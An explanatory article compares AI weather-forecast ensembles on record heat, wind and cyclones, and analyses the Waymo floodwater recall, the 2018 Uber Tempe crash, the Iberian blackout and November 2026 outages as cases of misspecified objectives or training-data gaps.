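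Developers can also train a model to produce a whole distribution from the start. Such probabilistic models generate an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. The paper compared both models with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physical simulations, both raw and after a standard statistical correction.

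The main measure for the occurrence of records was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 16% scores 0.71 if the record is broken and 0.03 if it isn't. The miss rate is the share of records that were hotter than every ensemble member. It varied across lead times of half a day to five days.

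| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble closes the large gap in miss rates between it and the AI models. The ensemble's raw forecasts were too close together, and spreading them out reduces the number of missed records. The Brier scores are better evidence because they also penalise false alarms, and the AI models stay ahead on them.

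These figures use ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and developers also used that analysis to fine-tune both AI models. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. These results support their conclusion, but about half of the records at these stations were still hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. A city that plans for the hottest member of an ensemble can therefore still face higher temperatures than it planned for.

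Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, for 2022 on a coarser grid and up to ten days ahead. Their score counts only the part of the forecast distribution beyond the record. Measured against ERA5, all four ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records. For heat, the improvement was 18–34% at two days and 2–10% at ten days.

They also examined which days produced the improvement. For WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts, about 99% of the improvement came from days when no heat record fell, because the model gave less probability to records that never happened. Avoiding these false alarms is useful, but on days when heat records did fall, WeatherNext 2 was no better than the physics-based ensemble. For cold far beyond the old record, the gains came from the days when records fell.

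None of this isolates the effect of the training objective, because the probabilistic models also differ from the deterministic ones in their design, training years and starting data. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because developers train both kinds on the same historical weather. In a May 2026 presentation, they said they were still evaluating the probabilistic models. The two studies from October suggest that their expectation was too pessimistic for heat.

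Good forecasts of local records don't prove that AI models can extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record for one town may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's global training data. Wessel and colleagues also say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the choices of a mean forecast and reference data explain much of the reported failure on heat.

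An operator can fix this by asking for a probability. Suppose a town can open cooling centres for €20,000, and failing to open them on a record day would cost €500,000. By the earlier rule for handing over, the town should open them whenever the chance of a record is above 4%. A 16% chance is four times that threshold, but the operator could not learn that chance from a forecast of 38°C.

### Wind and cyclones

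The case is weaker for wind. In two-day forecasts of wind records, three of the AI ensembles tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16–19%. The fourth, a lightweight version of GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the old record, two of the three better models were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. A probabilistic objective therefore doesn't reliably remove the deficit in wind forecasts, and some of that deficit could still come from gaps in the data.

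A model can succeed at one task in forecasting tropical cyclones and fail at another. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones in 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave more probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference.

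The training data may have caused the failure. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and FGN's wind speeds resembled those in ERA5 even though its developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF's analysis, which has stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove ERA5 is the cause. If it is, adding more cyclones from ERA5 would not help, because their winds would also be too weak. The fault would then be in the label, since the model learned to predict reconstructed wind when forecasters need the real wind.

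Sun and colleagues' earlier experiment is a much cleaner test of missing data, because they removed strong cyclones from a model's training data but kept the objective the same. It confirms that gaps in training data can seriously harm performance, but the model was deterministic, so the result doesn't show how much performance a probabilistic model would lose.

### A Waymo car in floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

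According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit and "proceeded at reduced speed". It therefore did not fail to recognise the water, as it might have if its training data had too few floods. The defect is that on faster roads, the cars may slow down for such water but not stop.

The filing doesn't explain why. The space for a description of the cause is blank. At least three explanations fit the facts.

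- The software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, or too little to the danger of deep water. This would be a misspecified objective.
- The car may have recognised water but misjudged its depth or current, because its training data had few deep floods on fast roads. This would be a coverage gap.
- Engineers may have written a fixed rule to slow down for water, with puddles in mind. Since an objective includes whatever a system is told to do, this would also count as a misspecified objective.

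The car's logs could help show which fault caused the failure. Suppose that driving into deep water does €200,000 of harm on average, and that stopping in a fast lane does €2,000 of harm on average through collisions. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 1%. If the log shows that the car estimated 20% and drove on, the developers should examine its objective. If it estimated 0.1%, they should check whether floods were missing from the training data. The words "potentially untraversable" suggest that the estimate wasn't negligible, and the restriction to faster roads suggests a trade-off with traffic. Both are only weak evidence that the objective was at fault, because Waymo chose the words after the event.

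Waymo's engineers could run the full procedure by replaying the drive with each change in turn. The interim remedy doesn't help to identify the cause, because it works whatever the fault was. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

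Other Waymo filings have been more informative. For the school buses, NHTSA describes a remedy that stops the software from prioritizing moving out of other vehicles' way, which is a change of objective. For the construction zones, NHTSA (2026) names both possible faults but doesn't choose between them. Regulators could ask every manufacturer to state what the system detected, what it estimated, and why it selected the action it took. Without those answers, an outsider can't tell whether a software update fixed the fault that caused the failure.

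### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. In findings published in 2019, federal investigators from the NTSB described both a gap in what the system could handle and a badly chosen priority.

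| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Changed the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 seconds | Identified a bicycle in the car's path and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded a warning and began to slow down |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design made no allowance for people who cross a road away from a crossing, although people do so every day. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The NTSB's findings concern the design more than the training data, but the effect was like that of a gap in the training data.

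The software delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers had prioritized avoiding violent braking for hazards that weren't real. During the delay, the software checked the danger and the operator had time to react. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. These choices made the ride smoother and reduced false alarms, but they made the car less able to avoid a crash in the rare cases when the hazard was real.

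A rough calculation shows what each repair could have achieved. The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second, and at 1.2 seconds it had about 22 metres left. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared at that moment, its speed at the point of impact would have been

√(19² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7 metres per second

or about 26 km/h, compared with more than 60 km/h in the actual crash. This assumes that the brakes responded at once. Removing the delay would therefore have made the crash much less severe, and might have given Herzberg time to get clear.

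Recognising the pedestrian earlier would have helped more. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the same braking stops a car travelling at 19 metres per second in under three seconds, over about 26 metres. But better data alone might not have been enough, because the software would still have discarded her tracking history whenever its classification of her changed.

Uber later changed how the system handled pedestrians and removed the delay. It then replayed the crash with the revised software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The replay was a good check on the combined repairs, but it couldn't show how much each one contributed.

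The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's inattention while looking at a phone, not either technical fault. It listed Uber's weak safety management and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash. The technical faults still matter, because the operator was there to catch exactly such faults, and Uber had done little to make sure that this safeguard worked.

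### Blaming AI for the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 a blackout cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Xiao and colleagues use it as their main example of AI failing on a power grid. They say AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning, and they attribute the failure to both faults. In their account, the data didn't adequately represent rare disturbances, and the objective gave too little priority to stability.

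This account is weak because it doesn't identify any AI system that was running, the input it received, or what it should have done differently. An investigator therefore can't retrain the system or replay the failure. Xiao and colleagues also support their claim about missing disturbances with a paper from 2022, three years before the blackout.

Spain's government published its findings in June 2025, and an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report that October. Both give a more specific explanation, a cascade of excessive voltage. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. The grid collapsed within seconds. The Spanish inquiry found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day, and that some conventional power stations, which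 help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, had absorbed less than the rules required.

Both accounts explain what happened without AI. The investigator's earlier question of whether the output mattered applies here. Even if an AI system had given a warning a few seconds earlier, operators would have had little time to act, and the grid would still have lacked equipment to bring the voltage down. A much earlier warning might have helped, but AI would then be a missed opportunity rather than a cause.

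The blackout involved something like a misspecified objective, in rules that people had written. Many Spanish solar and wind plants had to keep a fixed ratio between reactive power and the power they delivered. They could follow that rule exactly while the voltage around them rose out of control. Spain has since changed its rules so that these plants can help control voltage. Training data could not have corrected the old rule, and looking for a faulty AI model would have drawn attention away from it.

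### The US outages of November 2026

Officials tied outages in the United States in November 2026 to hurried patching. If that explanation is right, the immediate fault was in how people changed the software, not in an AI model's training data or loss function.

The engineers should still ask why the patches were hurried and who wrote them. If an AI agent prepared a patch, they could apply the objective test to its instruction. "Install this fix tonight" rewards speed, whereas "install this fix after the test copy has run for an hour without errors" also protects the service. They could give the same agent each instruction on a copy of the system and count how often the service goes down. If a faulty patch breaks the copy whether an agent or an engineer installs it, the engineers should examine the patch and how the company tests its software.
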